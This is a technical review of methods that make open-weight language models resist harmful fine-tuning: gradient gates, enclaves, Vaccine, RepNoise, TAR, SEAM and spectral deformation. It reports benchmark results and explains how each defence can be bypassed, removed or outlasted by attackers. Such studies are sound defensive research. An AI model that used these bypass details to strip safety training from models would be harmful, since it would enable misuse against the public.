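Huang and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, placing it after the last Transformer layer (one of the repeated blocks that make up most of a language model). They used 100 harmful examples from each of three public collections: JailbreakBench, HarmBench and the unsafe part of BeaverTails. The attack trained only the last five Transformer layers, which all come before the gate. They set τ to the highest ratio in the defender's harmful data so that the gate would block all of those examples.

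| Model and dataset | Attack success before training (%) | After, without the gate (%) | After, with the gate (%) | Safe samples let through (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen, BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama, JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama, BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 3.5 | 69 |

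With the gate, the attack success rate is the same before and after training in all six cases. The set-up should produce this result, because harmful training can't change the model if the gate discards the gradient of every example and only layers before the gate can change. The result confirms that the rule works on examples it recognises. The set-up also favours the gate in the comparison with the three baseline defences (Booster, RepNoise and Antibody), which mostly did worse, because only the gate depends on part of the model staying fixed.

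On BeaverTails, where safe and harmful examples are harder to tell apart, about a fifth of the safe samples for Qwen and almost a third for Llama would contribute nothing to an honest user's training. The user might not notice, because the forward pass looks normal.

A slightly looser threshold lets more safe samples pass, but it also lets some harmful examples through. In a separate test with Qwen on BeaverTails, Huang and colleagues set τ to block 95% of the harmful examples used to build the gate. All the safe samples passed when they built the gate from about 200 examples, but only a little over 60% passed when they used 500. Collecting more harmful data widens the gate's coverage but makes harmful and safe states harder to separate.

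### Data outside the gate's coverage

On JailbreakBench and HarmBench, Huang and colleagues used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to attack the model. On BeaverTails, they built the gate from 100 examples and used 100 others to help set the threshold, so the defender had again seen the attacker's data in advance. They state this condition openly, but it favors the defense, since a real attacker has no reason to choose examples the defender holds.

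There is some evidence that the detector generalises. Harmful BeaverTails examples not used to build the gate still tended to have lower ratios than safe ones. But they came from the same dataset as the examples used to build it, and Huang and colleagues warn that even small changes in input format can make the null space ineffective.

Any harmful examples that get through the gate can weaken it against the rest. W and τ stay fixed, but the user is training the layers that produce the hidden states. In the two-dimensional example, suppose τ is 0.05. The state (3, 0.1) has a ratio of about 0.03, so the gate blocks it. If training on other data moves the same prompt's hidden state to (3, 0.3), the ratio rises to about 0.1 and the gate lets it through.

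Huang and colleagues observed this kind of drift in Qwen. They fixed the threshold on BeaverTails and then trained on data unlike those used for calibration. At the learning rate of the main attack, the gate still blocked every harmful sample, but the share of safe samples it let through fell from 79% to 59%. At 7.5 times that learning rate, it blocked no harmful samples by the end of training. They didn't measure the model's answers in this test, so the model hadn't necessarily become harmful.

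The appendix describes the new training data as benign, but the main text says that in this case a small fraction of harmful examples escapes the gate. If the appendix is right, an honest user could open the gate by accident. Ordinary training does not always have this effect. When Huang and colleagues trained both models on Alpaca at the lower learning rate, harmful and safe samples stayed largely separable, although the threshold for separating them shifted noticeably early on. They suggest doing some safe training before release and then setting the threshold.

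### Ways of keeping the gate in place

All these results assume that nobody removes the gate. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) studied the similar problem of letting people run a model on their own machines while its owner still controls its use. Their simplest design puts a check in front of the model that runs it only if the user has permission. They conclude that anyone with the weights can trivially find and remove the check. The gate has the same weakness because it is a separate part and the model works without it. Cheng and colleagues propose entangling the check with the model's computation so thoroughly that removing it destroys the model.

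Huang and colleagues propose a similar method called parameter fusion. They would train a single block to compute what the inverse adapter and the next Transformer layer compute together, and publish it in place of both. If someone then deleted the cubic layer, the fused block would receive inputs on the wrong scale. They describe this as a preliminary feasibility check, and they don't report how accurate the fused model is or how hard the fusion is to undo. Fusion also requires a Transformer layer after the gate, but the gate they tested comes after the last one. Fusion would disguise the adapter but leave the backward rule in the training software, and a fused block that imitated the adapter well would also pass gradients back in much the same way.

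Obfuscation scrambles a program so that people find it hard to follow, and it adds little computing time. Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. They prove that an ideal form, indistinguishability obfuscation, would give the owner the desired control, but it is far too slow for large models.

Encryption works better for parts of a model that a user is not supposed to use. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the neurons most relevant to particular tasks and gives each user keys only for permitted tasks. Accuracy fell to below 25% on forbidden tasks and by less than 2% on permitted ones. A safety gate has to run on every training example, so the user's machine would need it decrypted whenever it runs. Wang and colleagues leave the protection of parameters in use to secure hardware. Fully homomorphic encryption can compute on encrypted numbers,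 but Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times, and the owner would still have to decrypt every output.

Secure hardware is the most practical candidate. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The system in *DarkneTZ* (2020) already ran selected encrypted layers inside an enclave during both inference and fine-tuning. A gate in an enclave could discard gradients without interference from the user. It would also be fairly small, since the matrix W for Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 17 million entries, compared with the model's eight billion weights.

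Hiding W in the enclave would not be enough, because the gate returns its input. A user could bypass the enclave without learning W, and the rest of the model would work just as well. The enclave would have to hold something the model needs, such as several of its layers. Cheng and colleagues describe such a hybrid, with a small essential core in secure hardware and obfuscation around it, and they mention safety gates as a possible core. An attacker would then have to train a replacement for the core from its inputs and outputs. In their design this is expensive because the owner charges for each query, but people can run an openly released model as often as they like without that charge.

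Putting the whole model in an enclave would avoid the problem, but ordinary devices lack the secure memory and speed to run it there, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Some systems therefore keep only light calculations in the enclave and send disguised weights to an ordinary GPU. Zhou and colleagues found a weakness shared by several published disguises, and they used the disguised weights to build substitutes that performed much like the protected models.

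Newer data-centre hardware removes much of the size limit. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protected area can now include the GPU and its links to the processor. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which a remote party can check. A provider could withhold the decryption key until that record showed the gate was present.

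But the person the provider wants to restrain may own the machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that enclaves are not designed to withstand someone with physical access. Researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks in 2025, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected than others. A tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computation itself might withstand such attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists such a "secure weight module" as a research priority, but it is still only a proposal.

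### Whether the release is still open

A model with one sealed component and billions of trainable weights is more open than a fine-tuning service. Third parties could still download, run and adapt it, which is all that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) requires of an open-weight model.

Stricter definitions of open source exclude a model whose gate is encrypted or may not be removed. The Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to study and modify an AI system, and its separate elements, for any purpose. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties if their weights are public and their licence allows access, use, modification and distribution. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence lacking any of these rights does not qualify, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains. A provider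 who encrypted the gate, or whose licence banned its removal, would probably lose the exemption. A provider who published the gate under a permissive licence could keep the exemption, but would also be allowing users to remove the gate.

There is still a case for accepting some loss of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build safeguards into the architecture of open-weight models, though it describes such methods as early-stage and technically demanding. Gomes favours distributing weights widely with hardware controls, arguing that restricting access drives users towards unsupervised channels. Yet much of Gomes's argument for open weights concerns countries that lack advanced GPUs and would run smaller models on conventional servers. A model that needed recent secure hardware would be of little use to those countries.

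Those users could rent time in a guarded data centre, where the enclave would be most reliable. But they would then depend on a remote operator, much as customers of a fine-tuning service do. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) preferred cloud services to local copies and called control over models on users' own hardware "an uphill struggle".

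## Training the weights to resist or to break when tampered with

Someone who downloads a model can remove a projector or a gate and still have a working model, so several teams have tried to build the protection into the weights, which the model can't run without. Their approach relies on the fact that the course of fine-tuning depends on its starting point, which the defender chooses. If some settings of the weights let the model behave normally but make it respond badly to harmful training, the defender can publish one of them, and nobody has to enforce anything afterwards. The model can also stay fully open, with no sealed component or special hardware.

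### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, gave this idea its name and its first algorithm. They didn't try to make harmful fine-tuning impossible. They wanted to take away the head start that a released model gives, so that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". For an attacker with n training examples, they define the head start as

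E(n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θ_random, Dₙ)),

where M measures performance on the harmful task, Dₙ is the set of examples, f is a fine-tuning procedure and θ_random stands for untrained weights. Each maximum covers all the procedures the attacker can afford to try. In an ideal self-destructing model, E(n) is zero or less for harmful tasks and stays large for everything else.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), trains a model for how it will behave after someone else has trained it further. In an inner loop, the defender plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. In an outer loop, the defender changes the original weights by

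θ ← θ − η∇[L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σ L_harmful(θₖ)],

where θₖ is the copy after k steps. The minus sign in the brackets means that each update raises the loss an attacker would reach, while the other term keeps the model good at its proper job.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise each person's profession but not their gender. They first had to replace all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage for MLAC to remove. No method of this kind can stop a model from learning a task that is easy to learn from scratch.

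With the pronouns removed, an attacker who had 50 tries at finding good training settings did only about as well with the protected model as with an untrained one. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without simulating later training, made no apparent difference once fine-tuning began. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning gave nearly full protection against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

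That last result encouraged later work, but it comes from a two-way classification task in a tiny model. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must identify the harmful task in advance and collect data for it, and they warn against overconfidence in the mechanism.

### Two strategies and four templates

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower et al.) surveys fifteen defences of this type, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorts them by their intended effect on an attack. An anchoring defence keeps the harmful loss, L_h, high while the attacker tries to lower it. A self-destruction defence lets the harmful loss fall but makes the capability loss, L_c, rise as it does, so the attacker ends up with a broken model. Although MLAC was introduced in a paper titled *Self-Destructing Models*, it counts as anchoring because it blocks the harmful task and leaves the rest of the model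 alone.

They also sort the defences by how the defender represents the future attack during training. Every defence starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well. The defender then adds one of four terms to this loss. In the table, λ, α and β set the strengths of the terms.

| Template | Loss that the defender minimises | Strategy |
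|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), with the maximum over all δ in a set Δ | Anchoring |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | Anchoring |
| Simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is θ after a simulated attack | Either |
| Coupling | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | Self-destruction |

### Training under the worst small disturbance

The bounded-perturbation template treats fine-tuning as a disturbance of limited size. The defender looks for the disturbance δ that most weakens the model's refusals and trains the model to refuse despite it. If this works, the released weights lie in a broad basin where small movements in any direction leave the refusals intact.

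Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) gave the earliest example for language models in *Vaccine*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data with increasing shares of harmful examples and found that its activations on prompts it had learned to refuse drifted further as the share grew. They took this drift to be the cause of the lost refusals, although their measurements show only that drift and lost refusals increase together.

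Vaccine prepares the model for the drift by solving

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L(w, ε),

where w stands for the weights and L(w, ε) is the loss on refusals when the defender adds ε to the outputs of the layers. The number ρ limits the total size of the disturbance. Each training step takes two passes through the model. In the first pass, the defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's output and sets the disturbance for layer l to

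εₗ = ρ∇ₗL / ‖∇L‖.

For small disturbances, this choice of ε raises the loss more than any other of the same length. If the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 1, then ε is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the loss by about 3×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 5. A disturbance of the same length along the first axis would raise it by only about 3. In the second pass, the defender adds ε to the layers, computes the loss again and updates the weights to lower it.

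In 2024 tests on Llama-2, OPT and Vicuna models, Vaccine reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning on partly harmful data by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training. It lowered accuracy on the user's own task by at most 1.8%. Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for fine-tuning services, where harmful examples usually make up a small part of the data. The method needs a lot of memory because it stores activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces this by disturbing only selected layers.

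Two later methods apply the same approach to the weights instead of the activations. VAA perturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the group of refusal examples that the model currently handles worst. LoX requires no further training. It finds the main directions in which safety training moved the weights and moves the weights further along them, into a region its designers expect to be flatter.

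With all of these methods, the defender assumes that harmful training won't move the model outside the region covered by Δ. This assumption is risky in an open release, where the attacker decides how long to train.

### Removing what harmful training builds on

If safety training only suppresses harmful abilities, a few steps of fine-tuning can bring them back because they never left. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the underlying information instead, so that an attacker would have to teach it again. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

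L = ℓ_stability + αℓ_noise − βℓ_ascent.

The first term is the loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's ordinary ability. The last term is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign.

The middle term pushes the activations for harmful text, at each layer, towards random Gaussian noise. It is needed because a model can raise the harmful loss through changes near its output while its earlier layers still encode harmful text in a usable form. If the activations had exactly the same distribution whatever the harmful text was, they would contain no information about it for later layers to use. In practice, Rosati and colleagues train the model to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance, between a sample of activations and a sample of noise.

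The RepNoise experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. A classifier then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the model with RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, the score reached 0.77, so most of the protection comes from the noise.

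A control experiment by Rosati and colleagues suggests that missing information can't fully explain RepNoise's protection. They gave the same harmful training to a randomly initialised model, which starts with no knowledge. After 10,000 examples it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, because it had learned to imitate the harmful text. If RepNoise had only deleted knowledge, the protected model should have learned to imitate that text at least as easily. Its low score implies that RepNoise also left the weights in a state that made this kind of training slow. This helps a defender, but it differs from removing knowledge because an attacker might get round slow training by changing the settings, whereas they would have to supply any knowledge that was truly absent.

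The untrained model also got the highest harmfulness score in the comparison, although its output would be no help to a criminal.

Under this template, the defender assumes that the attacker can't easily restore what the model lacks at release. Rosati and colleagues limit their claim to harmful data from the same distribution as the data used for the defence. Their loss does not control what happens to the activations once an attacker starts supplying new examples.

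### Practising against simulated attacks

In the simulated-attack template, the defender attacks a copy of the model by training it, then uses the result to change the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. MLAC was the first method of this kind. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to a modern chat model in a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR).

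TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first train the model to map the hidden states for texts on the subject to random vectors. They then repeat the following steps 750 times:

1. Pick an attack from a prepared set and fine-tune a copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along the way, for instance every fourth step, measure a tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, on harmful text that the attack isn't using.
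3. Average the gradients of these losses to get g_TR.
4. Go back to the unattacked weights and compute a second gradient, g_retain, which keeps the model's predictions and hidden states on ordinary text close to what they were.
5. Update the unattacked weights with both gradients and discard the copy:

θ ← θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain).

Calculating g_TR exactly would require tracing how a change in the starting weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues instead write the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treat Δ as a constant, so they can use the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient for the original weights.

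Tamirisa and colleagues got better results when they chose L_TR to maximise entropy than when they chose it to maximise the attacker's own loss, as MLAC does. With the attacker's loss, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but it quickly came down again. Entropy is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability, and maximising it kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

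The defense also held for far more than the 64 attack steps simulated in training. In one biosecurity attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 1,100. When training simulated attacks of only 8, 16 or 32 steps, the loss plateaued at a lower level and for fewer steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They varied the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and whether the attack trained all the weights or only a few. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for expert knowledge in three hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with the unrelated subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

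| Subject | Undefended (%) | Best rival defence, after attacks (%) | TAR, before attacks (%) | TAR, after attacks (%) | General knowledge, undefended (%) | General knowledge, TAR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

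Although these were by far the strongest results of their time, the model's general-knowledge score fell by 7.5 to 12.6 points. A gentler setting in biosecurity kept that score at 62.5%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 39.9% after the attacks.

TAR did much less for refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a second version to keep preferring refusals after an attack. It complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests across five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model, so it was not well protected. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This experiment is the more relevant one because malicious fine-tuning usually aims to make a model comply with harmful requests.

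The defender in this template assumes that real attacks will resemble the simulated ones. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested an early version of TAR, it failed against attacks that trained on harmless text before moving on to biosecurity, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose to 58.7%. After they added a short attack of this type to the simulations, accuracy dropped to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that a defender can patch weaknesses one at a time, but it is also evidence that an attack nobody simulated may succeed after release, when it is too late for a patch. Resistance remained uneven against attacks that trained only a small number of weights and against some unfamiliar learning rates. It was consistent up to 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the training data.

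Harmless fine-tuning still works. Training the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% without restoring much hazardous knowledge. But when TAR resisted an attack, the model also lost general knowledge, so an honest user whose data included restricted material could damage the model by accident.

Other methods simulate the attack with less computation. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a single harmful step and penalises the resulting drop in harmful loss, so that later harmful steps achieve less. *Antibody* adds a similar penalty and trains the model to give a generic refusal after the simulated step. It also has a second stage that reweights examples during the user's fine-tuning, but only a provider who runs the training can apply this stage.

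Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated training run with a second neural network. This network reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA patch designed to make the model comply. The defender and the patch-making network then train in turns. With the patch in place, the defender minimises

−log σ(log p(safe answer) − log p(harmful answer)),

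where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the patch-making network learns to do the opposite. Sanyal and colleagues remove the patch before training the model on ordinary tasks, which they credit for its good scores there.

The AntiDote experiments used ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data. Harmful scores afterwards ranged from 5.1% to 9.8%, compared with 31.5% to 44.2% for ordinary safety training. On nine of the ten models, AntiDote also had higher accuracy on the harmless tasks. Its lead over Booster was smaller, usually a few points, and on one model Booster did slightly better. This attack is fairly mild for an open release, where an attacker can train on harmful data alone.

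Defenders can also use a simulated attack to make a model self-destruct, by training the attacked copy to fail. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. This is intended to make real harmful training move the weights towards the same collapse.

### Making harmful training damage everything else

In the coupling template, the defender ties harmful learning to general ability so that improving one damages the other. This requires no simulated attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) introduced SEAM, which uses gradients to create this tie.

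Let gₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. An attacker who takes a small step of size η against gₐ changes the harmless loss by about

−η(gₐ · g_b).

If the gradients of the harmful loss, gₐ, and the harmless loss, g_b, point in similar directions, a small gradient descent step on the harmful loss lowers both losses. SEAM trains the weights so that the gradients point in opposing directions, by minimising their cosine similarity. For example, if gₐ = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is −0.8. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the harmful loss then lowers that loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.08.

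To minimise the similarity, the defender needs to know how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. This information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which for a seven-billion-parameter model would have seven billion rows and columns. Wang and colleagues avoid computing it by nudging the weights slightly and measuring the gradients again. Their estimate is

(1/ε) × [(g_b(θ + ε(ḡₐ − cḡ_b)) − g_b(θ)) / ‖g_b(θ)‖ + (gₐ(θ + ε(ḡ_b − cḡₐ)) − gₐ(θ)) / ‖gₐ(θ)‖],

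where the bars mark gradients scaled to length one, c is their cosine similarity and ε is the size of the nudge. The error shrinks with ε, but if the nudge is too small, rounding errors take over. Wang and colleagues settled on 0.001.

The complete loss has two more terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more. The other trains refusals, which also keeps the model stable. When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient term, attacks no longer harmed general ability, which confirms that this term causes the self-destruction. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.

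Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples for 500 steps. Llama-2-7b lost little of its ordinary ability. Its average over four standard tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and its accuracy on school mathematics after harmless fine-tuning fell from 18.8% to 17.3%. They then ran eleven attacks with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, varying the optimiser, the learning rate and the use of LoRA. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its average test score stays above 30%. None of the attacks compromised the model. Weak attacks left it safe, and the strongest pushed its test score below 30%, where its answers were meaningless.

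The results are less clear-cut when the attacker's data differs from the defender's. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues built the defence from seven of the fourteen categories of harm in BeaverTails and attacked with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model's harmfulness reached 11.7% and its test score stayed at 49.7%, which narrowly met their definition of compromised. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% in the same attack. At higher learning rates, the defended model broke down as intended.

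The trap is also incomplete unless the gradients are exactly opposed. In the example above, a step against the sum of the two gradients lowers both losses, though by only a fifth as much as a step against gₐ lowers the harmful one. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on a mix of 20% harmful and 80% harmless examples, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6% and SEAM's to 9.5%. SEAM's test score didn't fall, so the model hadn't destroyed itself, and its low harmfulness must have come mainly from slower learning. The attack was short, and it still brought harmfulness to just under the 10% threshold. On the other hand, an honest user with a few harmful examples in a large dataset probably wouldn't ruin the model.

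*SDD* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) uses training data to tie a model's harmful abilities to its general ones. It teaches the model to respond to harmful prompts with fluent, helpful answers to a different question, such as how to make coffee. Training the model towards harmful answers necessarily makes these answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues expect general ability to decline too. Their theorem shows that this can happen under some settings of a simplified model, but not that it will happen in a real one, where making a coffee recipe less likely after a question about violence needn't affect the recipes the model gives in other contexts.

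Both methods rely on the coupling surviving the attack. SEAM shapes the gradients at and near the released weights, but each step the attacker takes changes the weights and therefore the gradients.

### The case for raising the cost

None of the teams behind these methods promises permanent protection. Tamirisa and colleagues write that tamper resistance "can eventually be circumvented". *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Safety Guidance Trigger, which shows how much a recent defence can delay an attack.

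Shin and colleagues first freeze the model and learn a single vector that makes the model refuse when inserted into a harmful prompt. They then train a copy of the model to have the same internal activations without the vector. This anchoring defence is not among the fifteen in the survey. Like RepNoise, it works on activations, but it moves them towards a refusal the model can already produce instead of towards noise. Shin and colleagues believe such a state is harder to undo.

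They attacked Qwen3-8B-Base by training all of its weights on harmful data, and GPT-5.1 rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful).

| Attack steps | Original base model | Standard instruction-tuned version | Booster | Safety Guidance Trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.09 | 1.57 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.39 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| 300 | 3.64 | 2.89 | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| 500 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 3.26 | 3.08 |

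The defended model scored about three points lower on MMLU than the base model and about one point lower than the instruction-tuned version. The defence held almost perfectly for 100 steps and reasonably well for 300. By 500, most of the protection had gone. Shin and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at the defence itself, and the score stayed at 1.04, but they report that attack only at 100 steps, when ordinary attacks were failing too. They acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited resources may eventually succeed. They argue that in practice both sides work with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and that slowing the attacker within this range is worthwhile.

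Henderson and colleagues argue more broadly that access restrictions fail when weights leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did, and that licences don't stop people who ignore them. A defence in the weights still applies after those measures have failed, and is useful alongside them even if it only makes an attack more expensive. They also worry that if people regularly adapt open models for harmful uses, regulators will restrict open release altogether. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a model anyone can easily adapt to cause serious harm may expose them to liability.

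These are good reasons to use a defence that adds little overhead, as SEAM and the Safety Guidance Trigger seem to, but weaker reasons to rely on one. By Henderson and colleagues' standard, an attack should take as many resources as training from scratch, and a few hundred extra steps on an eight-billion-parameter model are far less than that. In their own, longer tests, Zloczower and colleagues mostly found delay rather than prevention. Spectral deformation, which slows training by changing the curvature of the loss, is also meant to increase the resources an attacker needs.

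Fewer people also have to do the extra work than the argument implies. It would deter many casual attackers if each had to do it. But a successful attack produces an ordinary file of weights, so one capable person can do the training once and give everyone else the result.

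## Slowing harmful fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss

With TAR and RepNoise, defenders could find out how long an attack would be delayed only by running attacks. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a delay that a defender can set in advance. It treats resistance to fine-tuning as a question of convergence rate, the speed at which training reduces the loss, and slows training by increasing the curvature of the loss. The paper also proves that an informed attacker can undo this slowing, and works out what this requires of the attacker.

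### Why sharp curvature forces small steps

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is ½cw², where c is the curvature. The gradient is cw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes w to (1 − ηc)w. The weight gets closer to the minimum at zero only if ηc is between 0 and 2. The learning rate therefore has to be below 2 when c = 1, and below 0.0002 when c = 10,000. A larger rate moves the weight further from zero at every step, and training diverges.

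The delay comes from using one learning rate for directions with very different curvatures. A small rate alone wouldn't cause it, because higher curvature also makes the gradient steeper. In this example, a rate of 1/c reaches the minimum in one step, whatever c is. But if a second weight has a curvature of 1, a rate of 1/10,000 removes only a ten-thousandth of its error per step, so halving the error takes about 6,900 steps.

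In a real model, the largest singular value of the Hessian, σ₁(H), measures the sharpest curvature at the current weights. Let S be a limit that σ₁(H) never exceeds anywhere. Ordinary gradient descent can bring the size of the gradient down to ε within

(S‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ / ε)²

steps, where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ\* for the weights where training settles. Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients. On a bowl-shaped loss it gets within ε of the minimum in about

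√(2S‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε)

steps. Making S 10,000 times larger multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by 100. Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger S weakens the guarantee of fast training but doesn't prove that training will be slow.

Under the formulas, a defender could also slow harmful fine-tuning by moving the starting weights further from the harmful solution. But fine-tuning usually starts close to that solution, and Rosati and colleagues note that earlier attempts to increase the distance had little effect. Another option is to look for a starting point from which training gets stuck at a high loss. Such points are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and noisy training can escape them.

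The remaining option is to change the curvature so that the largest stable learning rate falls below the smallest useful one. Many language models learn almost nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶, so if training diverges at every higher rate, the attacker has no learning rate that works well.

### How a weight matrix sets the curvature

The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so Rosati and colleagues use a single weight matrix to derive a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value.

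For example, if a chain of three weights has output f = w₃w₂w₁x, the second derivative of f with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x. Multiplying w₂ by 10,000 therefore multiplies this entry of the Hessian by 10,000. The largest singular value of a matrix is never smaller than that of any block inside it, so one large entry makes the Hessian's largest singular value large too.

In a deeper network, some blocks of the Hessian have the form ABC, where B is a weight matrix and A and C depend on the data and the other layers. The bound is then

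σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

where σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C, chosen to make the bound as tight as possible. The angles measure how well the strong directions of the three matrices line up. If they are perpendicular, a cosine is zero and the bound is useless. In tests on small random networks the bound always held. When Rosati and colleagues set σ₁(B) to 1,000 in a three-layer network, the bound averaged 309 and the true curvature 580.

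Strictly, this is the curvature of the network's output. It carries over to the loss while the model still fits the training examples badly, as at the start of harmful training. Near the end of training, another term in the loss can partly offset it.

### The cancellation in SpecDef

A defender who simply enlarged a weight matrix would change the model's answers. Spectral deformation (SpecDef) avoids this by multiplying the largest singular values of a layer by a number α and inserting a compensating layer that divides by α along the same directions. If Σ holds the original singular values and Σ̃ the inflated ones, the layer becomes

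θ = UΣVᵀ = (UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ),

with the compensating layer in the first pair of brackets and the inflated layer in the second. For a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix and α = 10,000:

```
   original         compensating        inflated

   [ 2  0 ]    =    [ 0.0001  0 ]   ×   [ 20,000  0 ]
   [ 0  1 ]         [ 0       1 ]       [ 0       1 ]
```

The original layer turns the input (3, 4) into (6, 4). The inflated layer turns it into (60,000, 4), and the compensating layer brings that back to (6, 4).

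Raising the top-left entry of the original matrix by 0.001 changes the first output by 0.003, while raising the same entry of the compensating matrix by 0.001 changes it by 60. With the loss ½(output − target)², the curvature along that entry is 3² = 9 for the original matrix and 60,000² = 3.6 billion for the compensating matrix. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls from about 0.2 to less than a billionth.

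All the added curvature involves the weights of the new pair of layers. While the pair is unchanged from release, its two matrices cancel for every input, so the loss depends on the other weights as before, apart from rounding errors. Rosati and colleagues miss this in their proof for SpecDef. They derive the higher curvature from the layers on either side of the pair, but the two matrices are multiplied together there, which cancels the inflation. Their numerical checks use a block that includes the compensating layer, where the inflation does occur. SpecDef can therefore slow only training that changes the layers it has altered.

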